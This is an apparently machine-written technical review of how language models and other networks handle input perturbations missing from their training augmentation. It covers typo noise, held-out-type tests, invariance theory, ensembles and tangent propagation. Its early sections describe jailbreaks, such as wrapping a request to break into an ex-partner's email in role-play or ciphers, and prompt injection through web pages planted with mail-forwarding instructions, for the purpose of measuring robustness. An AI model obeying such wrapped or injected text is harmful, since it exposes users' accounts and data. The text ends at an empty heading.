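# Robustness of language models to kinds of perturbation missing from their training augmentation

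## What makes a perturbation new to a model

Developers now build language models into chat assistants, translation services and agents that carry out tasks for users. People misspell words, paste in stray formatting and phrase the same question in many different ways. A few deliberately alter their wording to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. A robust model gives the right output despite these changes. Developers usually pursue robustness by training on altered text, but users and attackers can produce alterations that the developers didn't think to include.

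Larger models still have this problem. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes language models as still sensitive to small changes that preserve meaning. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of altered multiple-choice questions and instructions, found that minor typos moderately reduced accuracy and that larger models had no consistent advantage.

### One sentence and one request

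A classifier that labels travel reviews as positive or negative should label "The journey to Leeds was pleasant." as positive. It should give the same label if the writer types "pleasamt", uses capitals throughout, doubles the full stop, or writes "We had a nice trip to Leeds" instead. Each of these is a perturbation, a change to an input that should leave the correct output the same. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, write a perturbation as a function g that turns an input x into x* = g(x; β), where β stands for the function's settings. A perturbation type is the family of changes that one such function can make. Zhang and colleagues apply eight types to a single sentence, including shuffled word order, random capitals, misplaced spaces and letters swapped for digits. Many more types are possible. Dhole, Gangal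 and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, gathered 117 text transformations from volunteers and were still inviting more.

Data augmentation means training on perturbed copies of examples while keeping the target output the same. If the Leeds sentence is labeled "positive" in the training set, the copy with "pleasamt" is too. The developer hopes the model f will become invariant, meaning that it returns the same output for an input x after a perturbation g as before it, or f(gx) = f(x). An invariant model can still be wrong, since a classifier that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly invariant.

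Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and the developer has trained the assistant to refuse. The same person can misspell the request, put it inside a role-play, or bury it in paragraphs of irrelevant instructions. The person's aim is the same in each case, so the assistant should still refuse. The request on its own is the clean prompt, and the request with irrelevant or misleading text around it is the wrapped prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as attacks by the system's primary user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's output.

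Prompt injection works through text written by someone other than the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains planted instructions to forward the user's mail. NIST attributes the weakness to models receiving data and instructions through one channel, which lets an attacker who controls the data insert commands. NIST calls this variety indirect because the attacker alters a resource that the model will read and never prompts the model as its user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by motive as well, since a jailbreaker wants prohibited content and an injector wants to hijack the task. The required invariance therefore differs. The model should refuse a jailbreak as it would refuse the clean prompt, but it should respond to an injection by continuing with the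 user's summary.

### Five kinds of text noise

Much of the evidence on transfer between perturbation types comes from machine translation, and from one set of spelling changes in particular. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, defined four artificial kinds and collected a fifth from real mistakes. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures how far a machine's translation shares its wording with a human reference translation. The scorer finds the share of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the reference, and combines the four shares:

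BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the output that match the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where c and r are the numbers of words in the output and the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A faithful translation loses points if its wording differs from the reference, so BLEU is a fair way to compare systems on the same test text but a poor way to compare across languages.

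The last column below gives the French-to-English scores of a model that Belinkov and Bisk trained only on clean text. It scored 42.54 on clean test text.

| Noise type | Rule | "pleasant" becomes | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | Swap two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | plesaant | 10.52 |
| Scrambled middle | Shuffle every letter except the first and last | pnaelsat | 9.71 |
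| Full scramble | Shuffle every letter | tsnpalea | 1.71 |
| Keyboard typo | Replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | pleasamt | 8.26 |
| Natural human error | Substitute a mistake that a real writer made | plesant | 17.42 |

Natural errors may look like the mildest of the five perturbations partly because they alter fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk took their French errors from Wikipedia's edit history and had a recorded mistake for only about 41% of the words in the test text, whereas the keyboard rule alters every word.

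### Five senses of "unseen"

Authors use "unseen" to mean several things. Zhang and colleagues apply it to any perturbation of the input to a model trained on clean text. Others apply it to a type of perturbation left out of a training mix that included several other types. At least five situations deserve separate names, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

| What is new | Training contained | The test contains | Claim under test |
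|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of input | Adjacent swaps in travel reviews | Adjacent swaps in medical notes | The invariance does not depend on subject matter |
| The strength | One altered letter per question | Seven altered letters per question | It extends to heavier doses of the same change |
| The combination | Swaps in some sentences, keyboard typos in others | Both in one sentence | Invariances learned apart also work together |
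| The type | Swaps and keyboard typos | Latin letters replaced by identical-looking Cyrillic ones | Practice on some rules protects against a different rule |
| Who chooses | Swaps and typos drawn at random | Whatever change an attacker finds to work | Protection holds in the worst case |

Each of these has a counterpart in requests that models refuse. A model trained to refuse requests about email accounts even when they are framed as role-play might be given a role-play request about bank accounts, a much longer role-play, or role-play combined with a cipher.

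Experiments exist for most of these rows, though the papers do not always specify which row their experiments belong to. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) varied strength by altering one, four or seven characters per question. *RemoteShield* (2026) tested a model that answers queries about satellite images on the Cyrillic substitution, a type missing from its training. When Belinkov and Bisk mixed noise types in training, they drew one type for each sentence, and they then tested each type separately. A sentence with both a scramble and a typo would therefore have been a new combination even for their best-prepared model.

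In the first four rows, the tester draws perturbations by a fixed rule and reports an average, whereas the attacker in the last row searches for a perturbation that works. Suppose that 2% of the possible rewordings of a request get an answer. Random testing gives a failure rate of 2%, but an attacker who tries 200 independent rewordings has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The attacker can do this even with the types of perturbation that the developer trained on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, test models against a fixed set of known techniques, one message at a time and without adjusting them to the target, so their results cover known jailbreaks, not the searching attacker in the last row. Their rules bar grading any model that helped to build or tune the attacks, since attacks fitted to a model put it at a disadvantage.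 One such model was inadvertently graded, and they warn that its measured weakness may be overstated.

The border between new and old types is less firm than the table suggests. Every adjacent swap is also a possible outcome of scrambling the middle of a word, and every scrambled middle is a possible full scramble. A model that trains on full scrambles and then handles swaps has therefore handled a milder case of a type it trained on. New types also differ in how far they are from the training types. A Cyrillic look-alike follows a new rule but still changes only single characters, so success on it would be weak evidence that the model can handle role-play.

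### A fair test of transfer

The held-out-type test is the basic instrument for the fourth row. The experimenter trains one model on perturbations of some types, leaves another type out, and tests on the type left out. A second model, the baseline, trains on the same amount of data without augmentation and takes the same test. For training type a and held-out type b, the quantity of interest is a difference:

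transfer gain (a → b) = score on b after training with a − score on b after training without augmentation

The training sets should be the same size because extra examples can help by themselves. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, followed this design with a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set held 1,400 examples, and in the augmented sets half of these were edits of a single type, such as inserting or replacing words. The edits were meant to change the correct answer, so they tested whether a model notices relevant changes rather than whether it ignores irrelevant ones, but the comparison works the same way. A model trained on insertions scored 67.8% on examples with replaced words, below the baseline's 75.2%, so the training did not transfer to replacements. On deletions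 the same model scored 69.8%, above the baseline's 65.8%.

Without a baseline, a high score on a new perturbation is weak evidence that augmentation helped, since the model may already have been robust. Belinkov and Bisk built a translation model that represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so scrambling the letters doesn't change the representation. A French version trained on keyboard typos scored 31.88 BLEU on scrambled text, which was absent from its training, but the version trained on clean text scored higher, at 34.26.

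Any robustness a large language model has before augmentation usually comes from its training data. That data includes typos, and experimenters can seldom list everything in it, so "held out" can only mean absent from the augmentation. *Robustness of Prompting* reports that its method helped less on reordered words, and suggests this is probably because models trained on varied text already cope with minor reordering. *RemoteShield* compares its model with the one it started from. Its model did better on all three measures on Cyrillic look-alikes, which is evidence of transfer to one held-out type.

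Jailbreaks are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the behaviour the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues compute it as the number of responses that violate a written safety standard divided by the number of attack prompts evaluated, and compare it with the rate for the same requests without any wrapping. Across eight models, this baseline was 11.08% and the attack success rate was 18.65%. The baseline matters more for single topics. Under attack, models gave unsafe responses to 16.67% of requests about violent crime and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. Without the wrapping, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The attacks broke down a strong tendency to refuse requests about violent crime but did not increase unsafe responses to requests for sexual content.

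A low attack success rate deserves as much suspicion as a high robustness score, because the model may have failed to understand an encoded request or may reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Some researchers count any response short of an outright refusal as a success, while others count only responses that deliver what the attacker asked for, so rates for the same attack can differ widely. The automated judges in this benchmark also labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

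### When the output ought to change

All of this assumes that perturbations preserve labels, meaning that the correct output for the perturbed text gx is the same as for the original text x. Augmentation copies the label of x onto gx, so a perturbation that changes the correct output adds wrong labels to the training set.

The size of an edit is no guide to whether it changes the correct label. Negating "The journey to Leeds was pleasant" by adding "not" is a smaller edit than fully scrambling the sentence, but it changes the correct label from "positive" to "negative".

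Tone is harder to judge, because whether a change in tone alters the meaning depends on the task. "The journey to Leeds was fine, I suppose" works as a paraphrase if the task is to extract the destination, but not if it is to predict a star rating. Dhole and colleagues give the example of changing "happy" to "very happy", which matters more for judging sentiment than for writing a summary. They sorted 89 of their transformations by effect on meaning and marked only 40 as always preserving it. Surprisingly, the meaning-preserving transformations lowered one sentiment classifier's accuracy by 9.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 for those that might change the meaning. They caution that contributors assigned many of these tags by hand and may have been inconsistent.

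Some edits keep the label but change the task. In *LANTERN*, replacing the correct choice with "None of these" was among the most damaging alterations. The correct letter stays the same, but the model must now rule out every other option instead of just recognising the right one. It is debatable whether a drop in accuracy here shows fragility or just a harder problem.

A model can be too invariant, and researchers have measured this fault in image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) linked this fault to robustness training. Defences against small pixel changes made classifiers of handwritten digits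 ignore changes to the digit itself, and attacks that exploited this could reduce their true accuracy to that of random guessing.

For a chat assistant, the corresponding risk is ignoring text around a request that changes the right answer. If the user in the email account example adds that the account is their own and they have lost the password, the helpful answer is now a set of recovery steps. A model that had learned to disregard everything around the request would wrongly refuse. But an attacker can type the same words, and the model can't tell from the text alone who is telling the truth. The same risk arises with injection, because a user who says "follow the checklist in this document" has made the document's instructions legitimate.

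Whether a frame counts as irrelevant wrapping is a policy decision, and it can differ by subject. Under the safety standard that Maple and colleagues apply, a factual or narrative treatment of most hazards earns a neutral mark for attitude, but child sexual exploitation has no exemption for narrative and no presumption of benign intent. Because a fictional frame can change the verdict for most hazards but not for child sexual exploitation, a developer who augments with fictional frames has to decide the correct output for each topic before copying any labels.

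## What data augmentation teaches and where the learned invariance stops

Data augmentation is easy to apply to almost any model because it changes the training examples and leaves the model's design alone. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, still describe its role as only partly understood. But the quantity that augmented training minimises is well defined, and it explains a good deal about where the resulting invariance ends.

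### The augmented risk

Training scores each output with a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the output f(x) moves away from the target y. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over n examples. Augmented training lowers an average over perturbed copies of those examples:

augmented risk = (1/n) × Σᵢ E_g[ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)]

E_g is the average over perturbations g drawn from the developer's chosen set. An input's orbit is all the versions of it that the set can produce. If the orbits are small, training can include every version; otherwise it uses a random sample.

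The formula compares each copy's output with the label separately, and never compares f(gx) with f(x). Suppose the label for "The journey to Leeds was pleasant" is 1 and the loss is squared error. Model A outputs 0.9 for both the clean sentence and a misspelled copy. Model B outputs 1.0 for the clean sentence and 0.9 for the copy. Only A is invariant on this pair, but B has the lower augmented risk, because its average loss is 0.005 and A's is 0.01. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) write in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that the objective is to minimise an averaged risk, "not to find a symmetric function".

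Augmentation does push towards invariance indirectly. With squared error, the average loss over the copies of one example splits exactly into two parts:

average loss = (average output − label)² + variance of the outputs across copies

For A the parts are 0.01 and 0, and for B they are 0.0025 and 0.0025. The variance term penalises disagreement between copies, but a model with some disagreement can still have a lower total loss if it is accurate enough. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2019) derives an approximate version of this decomposition for other smooth convex losses. The result covers kernel classifiers, which apply adjustable weights to a fixed set of features. When perturbations change those features only a little, augmentation acts like training on averaged features with an added penalty on variance.

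Both parts concern only copies of training examples. Once a network fits every sampled copy perfectly, its loss is zero regardless of what it outputs for other inputs.

Lyle and colleagues show that the augmented risk is a less noisy estimate of a model's true error, provided that perturbed inputs are as common in real data as the originals. Rotated copies of photographs taken from directly overhead might meet that condition, but typos don't, because ordinary text contains far fewer misspellings than a training set with a misspelled copy of every sentence. A developer who trains on such a set is optimising for messier text than most users will type.

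Bouyahia and colleagues describe a related trade-off that depends on the maximum distance the augmentations can move an input. Small movements keep the training data realistic but do little to reduce overfitting, while large ones reduce overfitting but introduce bias and greater sensitivity to the developer's choice of augmentations. Their bound applies to the gap between a model's training error and its expected error on new data, and it gives no guarantee about perturbations outside the chosen set.

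### When the best model has to be invariant

Lyle and colleagues prove that minimising the augmented risk guarantees exact invariance in one setting. The model must be linear, which means that it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The loss must be strictly convex, which means that the loss at the average of two different outputs is lower than the average of their two losses. The perturbations must act linearly on the input and form a group, a set of transformations that one can chain or undo without leaving the set, such as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

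A small example shows why the proof works. Suppose a linear model scores travel reviews from two numbers, a for the amount of praise in the first half and b for the amount in the second. Swapping the halves should not change the score. A model with weights 3 and 1 scores a review with a = 1 and b = 0 at 3, and its swapped copy at 1. If the correct score is 2, each output is off by 1 and the average squared error is 1. Averaging the weights with their swapped version gives 2 and 2, so the model scores both copies at 2 and the error is zero.

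The same step works for any unequal weights. Averaging them produces a model whose output on each copy is the average of the old outputs, and because the loss is strictly convex, this model has a lower loss. Unequal weights therefore can't minimise the loss. Since 2a + 2b equals 2b + 2a for every a and b, the invariance holds for reviews of any subject, including subjects absent from training.

The training data must still determine the weights uniquely. If every training review had a = b, weights of 3 and 1 would fit as well as 2 and 2, but they would give different outputs for a new review with a ≠ b and its swapped copy. Lyle's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, states the theorem more narrowly, for squared error and a unique best linear predictor. The uniqueness condition rules out such ties.

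The averaging step fails for deep networks. In a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, but a single non-linear unit is enough to make the two differ. For example, f(a, b) = max(0, a − b) has weights 1 and −1, and swapping its inputs gives max(0, b − a), which has weights −1 and 1. The average of the two outputs is |a − b|/2, which is invariant to the swap. But the averaged weights are both 0, so a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. Because the averaged network may fit the data worse than the original, the argument no longer rules out a minimiser whose output varies across copies.

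This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that deep networks fail. A network could still happen to learn a general rule, and it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

### Rotations that stay with the images they came from

Lyle and colleagues trained simple, fully connected networks to classify small black-and-white images of either handwritten digits or clothing. The training data included copies of the images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. They then measured how much a network's outputs varied across the four rotations of a test image.

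Each network's outputs varied little across rotations of unseen images of the kind it had trained on. As training went on, the digit network's outputs varied less across rotated digits but more across rotated clothing.

Part of that rise may be growing confidence, since an untrained network has low confidence on every input, so its outputs have little room to vary. Both networks trained with rotations, so the comparison doesn't measure the transfer gain over a network trained without rotations. Still, if the digit network had learned general rotation invariance, its outputs would not have varied across either set.

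In the thesis, Lyle returns to the experiment and notes that the digit and clothing networks differed in how well their invariance carried over. Clothing images are more visually diverse, and Lyle suggests that learned invariances may hold for inputs that fall between training examples but less well for inputs beyond them.

The thesis also uses gradients to test for memorisation. A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the weights to reduce the loss on one example. If a network treated four rotations of a photograph as one object, their gradients would align, and a correction for one rotation would correct the others. Lyle compared batches of 32 unrelated photographs with batches of 8 photographs in four rotations each. A network with built-in rotation invariance can produce at most 8 independent gradients for a rotated batch. In a network trained with augmentation, the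 gradients for rotations of one photograph were no better aligned than those for different photographs. Such a network can give matching outputs for all four rotations even though it learned each one more or less separately.

Invariance learned on some classes can also fail to transfer to others in the same dataset. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters with 4,828 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, and rotated each image by a random angle. The classifiers' predictions were much less stable under rotation for rare characters than for common ones, even though rotation affects every character in the same way and a classifier could in principle apply what it learned from the common characters to the rare ones. The results were similar for changes in background brightness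 and stroke thickness.

Rare classes had fewer original images as well as fewer rotations, so Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of originals and varied only the number of transformed versions. The pattern remained, which suggests that the shortage of rotations was the main cause. Showing the rare images more often helped somewhat, but repetition adds no new angles. They got better results by training a second model to imitate the brightness or thickness changes and using it to augment the rare classes, which the learned invariance had not reached.

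Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, left the smallest gap they could in the training data. They rotated every digit to eight evenly spaced angles and withheld one pose of one digit, such as all the upright 5s. Training still included 5s in the other seven poses and all the other digits upright, so only the combination was new. They repeated the test for each digit with a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which slides small filters across the image), and a vision transformer (which is similar to the networks behind language models).

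All three networks did far worse on the withheld pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but training on more angles did, and with enough of them the networks classified the withheld pose correctly.

Perin and Deny's theory suggests that this improvement comes from extra angles narrowing the gap the network has to bridge, rather than from the network learning rotation. With eight angles, the nearest training 5 is 45 degrees away from upright, while with 36 it would be only 10 degrees away and look almost the same.

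The theory treats a very wide network as a form of kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. Picture two digits, one labeled +1 and the other −1, with their rotated copies placed alternately around a ring. One can break the similarities between these images into waves around the ring, from slow to fast, each with a strength λ. The labels run +1, −1, +1, −1, which is the fastest possible wave, with strength λ_N. If the experimenter withholds one image, the prediction for it misses by

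error = (1/λ_N) ÷ (average of 1/λ over all the waves)

and it falls on the correct side whenever the error is below 1. Suppose there are only four images and the strengths are 4, 1, 1 and 0.5, with 0.5 for the fastest wave. The error is 2 ÷ 1.06, or about 1.9, so the network misclassifies the missing image. Making the two digits less alike strengthens the fastest wave. If its strength rises to 2, the error drops to 0.5 ÷ 0.69, about 0.7, and the network is right. Adding angles works on the other half of the fraction, because it adds waves with tiny strengths, and their inverses are huge.

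A network handles the missing pose when, under its own measure of similarity, the classes are well separated and the orbit is densely sampled. Nothing in the formula corresponds to learning about rotation from one digit and applying it to another. Perin and Deny found that the formula also roughly tracked the behaviour of ordinary trained networks. Accuracy rose gradually as they added angles, with no sudden jump to suggest that the networks had discovered a rule.

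The paper's theory assumes that a network's measure of similarity stays fixed during training, so networks that learn new features could do better. One convolutional network, which averages its final features over all positions in the image, made few errors on withheld rotations even though its design guarantees invariance only to shifts. The paper doesn't fully explain this result.

All of these experiments used transformations that the networks had trained on. The new element was the clothing, the rare character or the upright 5. That is normally an easier test than a transformation missing from training, such as blurring for the digit network. If training on rotated digits doesn't even help with rotated shirts, there is little reason to expect it to help with blur.

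This is a reason for doubt but not proof. A slightly blurred digit may be closer to the training images than a rotated shirt is. Augmentation can also improve a model in general, and Lyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which it helped on test sets without the augmenting transformations. The networks here were also small and trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already trained on a very wide variety of text before anyone augments its prompts.

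### Invariance in the average of many networks

Augmentation can produce invariance far from the training data in an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting weights whose outputs are averaged. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that ensembles trained with full augmentation over a finite group are equivariant for every input and at every stage of training. An equivariant model's output changes in step with its input, as the outline of an apple should turn when the picture turns. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

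Their proof assumes infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide, and training that includes every transformation in the group. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width and allowed the transformations to be sampled at random. They still require symmetric random starting weights, meaning that a set of weights and its transformed version are equally likely, and an architecture that does not favour one version over the other.

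In the earlier example, a network that starts with weights 1 and −1 is as likely as one that starts with weights −1 and 1. Training on both orders of every example changes the two networks in mirror-image ways, so the trained networks still come in equally likely pairs. Each network may favour one order of the inputs, but averaging their outputs works here, although averaging their weights failed. The average of max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) is |a − b|/2, which favours neither order on any input, familiar or not.

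The ensemble is therefore invariant before training begins, and augmentation only preserves that invariance during training. The individual networks can vary as much as the ones Lyle and colleagues studied, so the two sets of findings are compatible. The theorems also don't cover the withheld-pose experiment, because leaving out the upright 5s makes the augmentation incomplete.

Gerken and Kessel compared an ensemble of 100 members with a single network that had roughly as many parameters as the whole ensemble. They trained both on rotated images of clothing and tested them on digits. For each digit image, they counted how many images in its orbit (the original and its rotated copies) received the same prediction as the original. The table converts their average counts into shares of the rotated copies alone.

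| Rotations in the group | Ensemble: share agreeing | Single network: share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 8 | 96% | 82% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% |

The single network's 80% shows considerable but far from complete invariance. Transfer from clothing to digits may be easier than the reverse, given Lyle's remark about visual diversity. Nordenfors and Flinth tested transfer from digits to greyscale photographs of objects such as cars, using 1,000 small networks. On average, 3.89 of the 4 images in an orbit, including the unrotated one, received the same prediction. When they used lopsided filters and ordinary starting weights, which violate both conditions, the figure fell to 3.66. That is still surprisingly high, and they say their theory can't fully explain it.

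These tests measure the ensemble's consistency, not its accuracy, because a digit classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a car.

The theorems are hard to apply to a deployed language model. Developers usually serve one model, and running a hundred copies would multiply the computation required. Fine-tuning normally starts from a single set of pretrained weights, so there is no reason to expect the symmetric random initialization that the proof requires. Many text perturbations also don't form a group. For example, a keyboard slip that turns "n" into "m" has no inverse, because the resulting text doesn't show which m's used to be n's.

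Where the theorems apply, they guarantee equivariance only to the group of transformations used in training. Nordenfors and Flinth note that augmenting with part of a larger group gives equivariance to that part. For continuous rotation, Gerken and Kessel bound the remaining error by the gap between any rotation and the nearest one used in training. In line with that bound, an ensemble trained on 16 angles made the same prediction for more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations.

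### Perturbations covered by composition

Augmentation also covers some untrained perturbations because they are combinations of trained ones. If a model f is invariant to both g and h on every input x, then f(g(h(x))) = f(h(x)) = f(x), so it is also invariant to applying one after the other.

Let g swap the first two letters of a word and h swap the second and third. Applying g, then h, then g again swaps the first and third letters, taking "cat" to "act", "atc" and finally "tac". A model that is exactly invariant to g and h must give "tac" the same output as "cat", even if its training never included swaps of the first and third letters.

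Repeatedly swapping neighbouring letters can put a word's letters in any order. Belinkov and Bisk's adjacent swaps never move the first or last letter, so repeating them can produce any order of the middle letters but not a scramble of the whole word. Reordering the six middle letters of "pleasant" takes at most 14 swaps, because the two a's never have to be swapped with each other.

When invariance is only approximate, the errors can add up. If each swap changes the output by at most ε, a chain of k swaps can change it by as much as kε. If ε is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, three swaps could move the output by 0.12 and 14 swaps by 0.56, which is enough to turn a confident "positive" into a "negative". This is the worst case, and in practice some of the errors may cancel.

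The words "every input" matter as much as the size of ε. Augmentation with one swap per word trains the model on "cat" and "act", but not on the step from "act" to "atc". Later swaps in the chain start from strings that are already garbled, and the image experiments give little reason to assume that a learned invariance holds on inputs unlike the training examples.

Exact invariance would also go too far. A model that ignored every swap of neighbouring letters could not distinguish "united" from "untied".

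A model can be perfectly invariant to one type of perturbation and not at all invariant to another. Letter swaps, for example, only reorder the letters a word already has, so no series of swaps can turn "pleasant" into "pleasamt". A classifier that used only the count of each letter would give the same output for every reordering of a word, but replacing a single letter could change its output by any amount.

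The same reasoning applies to wrapped prompts. Suppose that putting a request into a role-play frame or a particular cipher never changed whether an assistant refused it, even if the request was already wrapped. The assistant would then also refuse an enciphered role-play version of any request it refuses in plain form, even though its training never included that combination. But no sequence of role-play frames and ciphers translates a request into another language, so the assistant might still answer a translated version.

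## Tangent propagation and invariance to small changes

Data augmentation encourages invariance by training the model on labelled, perturbed copies of examples, whereas tangent propagation directly penalises the model's sensitivity to a perturbation. Tangent propagation suits transformations that vary continuously, such as rotating an image. For these, we can derive quite precisely which untrained transformations a trained invariance covers.

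### A penalty on the slope

In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, treated an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel. A 16 × 16 image is then a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and rotating it gradually moves the point along a curve. The tangent vector is the direction of that curve at the original image. To find it, one rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel, and divides by the angle:

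t(x) = [g(x; α) − x] / α, for a very small α

Here g(x; α) is the input x after a transformation of size α, and g(x; 0) is x itself. The developer chooses the transformations, and each one gives every training image its own tangent vector. Tangent propagation then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For a model with one output,

total cost = ordinary loss + μ × Σᵢ Σₖ [∇f(xᵢ) · tₖ(xᵢ)]²

The sums run over training examples i and transformations k, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the input, not the network's weights, so it lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Its dot product with a tangent vector is the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the transformation begins. Unlike the augmented risk, the penalty contains no label and depends only on how the model's output changes when the input is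 slightly transformed.

Take the function f(x, y) = x² + y² at the point (3, 4), where its value is 25 and its gradient is (6, 8). Rotation about the origin moves the point in the direction (−4, 3), and enlargement moves it in the direction (3, 4). The two derivatives are:

- rotation: 6 × (−4) + 8 × 3 = 0
- scaling: 6 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 50

The function is the squared distance from the origin, so rotating the input about the origin doesn't change the output. But enlarging the input by 1% raises the output by about 0.5. A penalty only on sensitivity to rotation would be zero here, so it would not reduce the sensitivity to scaling.

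### The cost, and the link to augmentation

Each tangent vector adds a forward and a backward pass through the network during training. Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Backpropagation*, give the example of an image classifier that takes six times as long to train when it is trained to ignore five transformations. Running the trained network takes no extra computation. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, recommend using one tangent vector per example and taking the transformations in turn, which makes training converge faster.

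Tangent propagation can still take less computation than augmentation. Simard and colleagues argue that training on slightly distorted copies is inefficient because they are so similar to the originals that they add little information. They compared the two methods on a toy problem, a function with a single input and three flat stretches. Tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies. Each pass also took less computation, making tangent propagation about ten times faster overall. Their experiment on handwritten digits compared tangent propagation only with ordinary training and used ordinary test digits, so it provides no evidence of transfer to other transformations.

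In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, Leen proved that augmenting with small random transformations is approximately the same as adding the tangent penalty, with μ equal to the variance of the transformations' sizes. The result requires that the sizes average zero and are uncorrelated across transformations, and that the network is flexible enough to fit the average target for every clean input.

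For the earlier function, the tangent penalty is close to the average squared error when the changes are small. Suppose the correct output at (3, 4) is 25, and training enlarges or shrinks the input by 1% with equal chance. The outputs are 25.5025 and 24.5025, and their average squared error is 0.25001. The tangent penalty is 0.01² × 50², or 0.25. If training changes the size by 50% instead, the average squared error is 664 and the penalty is 625, because the penalty leaves out the function's curvature.

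The equivalence applies to the weights that minimise the cost. Leen did not compare how quickly the two methods reach those weights, so the result is compatible with the tenfold speed-up. The equivalence also means that the limits of tangent propagation apply, at least approximately, to augmentation with small perturbations.

### Untrained transformations that come free

Directional derivatives are linear. For any two tangent vectors t₁ and t₂ and any numbers a and b,

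∇f · (a t₁ + b t₂) = a (∇f · t₁) + b (∇f · t₂)

If both derivatives on the right are zero, so is the one on the left. So if small horizontal and vertical shifts don't change a classifier's output, small diagonal shifts don't either.

Some of the transformations covered this way look quite different from the trained ones. Slanting a handwritten digit moves each part of it sideways in proportion to its height. A diagonal stretch lengthens the digit along one diagonal and shortens it along the other. For small amounts, a slant is the sum of half a rotation and half a diagonal stretch. Written as matrices acting on a pixel's two coordinates, with rows separated by semicolons:

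[0 1; 0 0] = ½ [0 1; −1 0] + ½ [0 1; 1 0]

Simard and colleagues list six directions that generate every linear change of an image's coordinates: two shifts, a rotation, an expansion and two stretches. If a network has zero derivatives for rotation and diagonal stretching, its derivative for slanting must also be zero, even if it never trained on a slanted digit. Transfer to this held-out type is guaranteed only at the training images and only to first order, which ignores effects that grow with the square of the transformation's size.

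The guarantee covers only those combinations. Thickening the pen strokes is not a change of coordinates, and Simard and colleagues gave it its own tangent vector in their work on comparing digits. Six tangent vectors constrain at most six of the 256 dimensions of a small image, so the output can change freely in at least 250.

Training also rarely makes the derivatives along the trained tangent vectors exactly zero, and the derivative along a new vector can be much larger. If two trained vectors t₁ and t₂ point in nearly the same direction, a new one may equal 10t₁ − 10t₂. Derivatives of 0.04 along t₁ and −0.04 along t₂ would then give a derivative of 0.8 along the new vector.

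Adding tangent vectors until they cover every direction does not solve the problem, because some changes to the input should alter the model's output. In the two-dimensional example, rotation and scaling together span the whole plane. A model with zero derivatives in both directions would have zero gradient at that point, so to first order its output would not change in response to any perturbation.

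### How small the changes must be

Suppose a model's output is cos(4θ), where θ is the angle by which its input image is rotated. The slope is −4 sin(4θ), which is zero for an upright image, so the tangent penalty there is zero too. The output falls only from 1 to 0.998 after a rotation of one degree, but it is 0.77 at 10 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees.

Adding quarter turns to the training data would not expose the problem, because at 90, 180 and 270 degrees the output is again 1 and the slope is again zero. A model can fit all four quarter turns perfectly, satisfy the tangent penalty at each, and still reverse its answer halfway between them. A single training copy at 45 degrees would expose the problem.

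This restriction to small changes is partly an advantage because, as Simard and colleagues point out, full rotation invariance would make a 6 indistinguishable from a 9. How large a change is safe depends on the task and can't be determined from a derivative at a single point.

### Rotation and translation together

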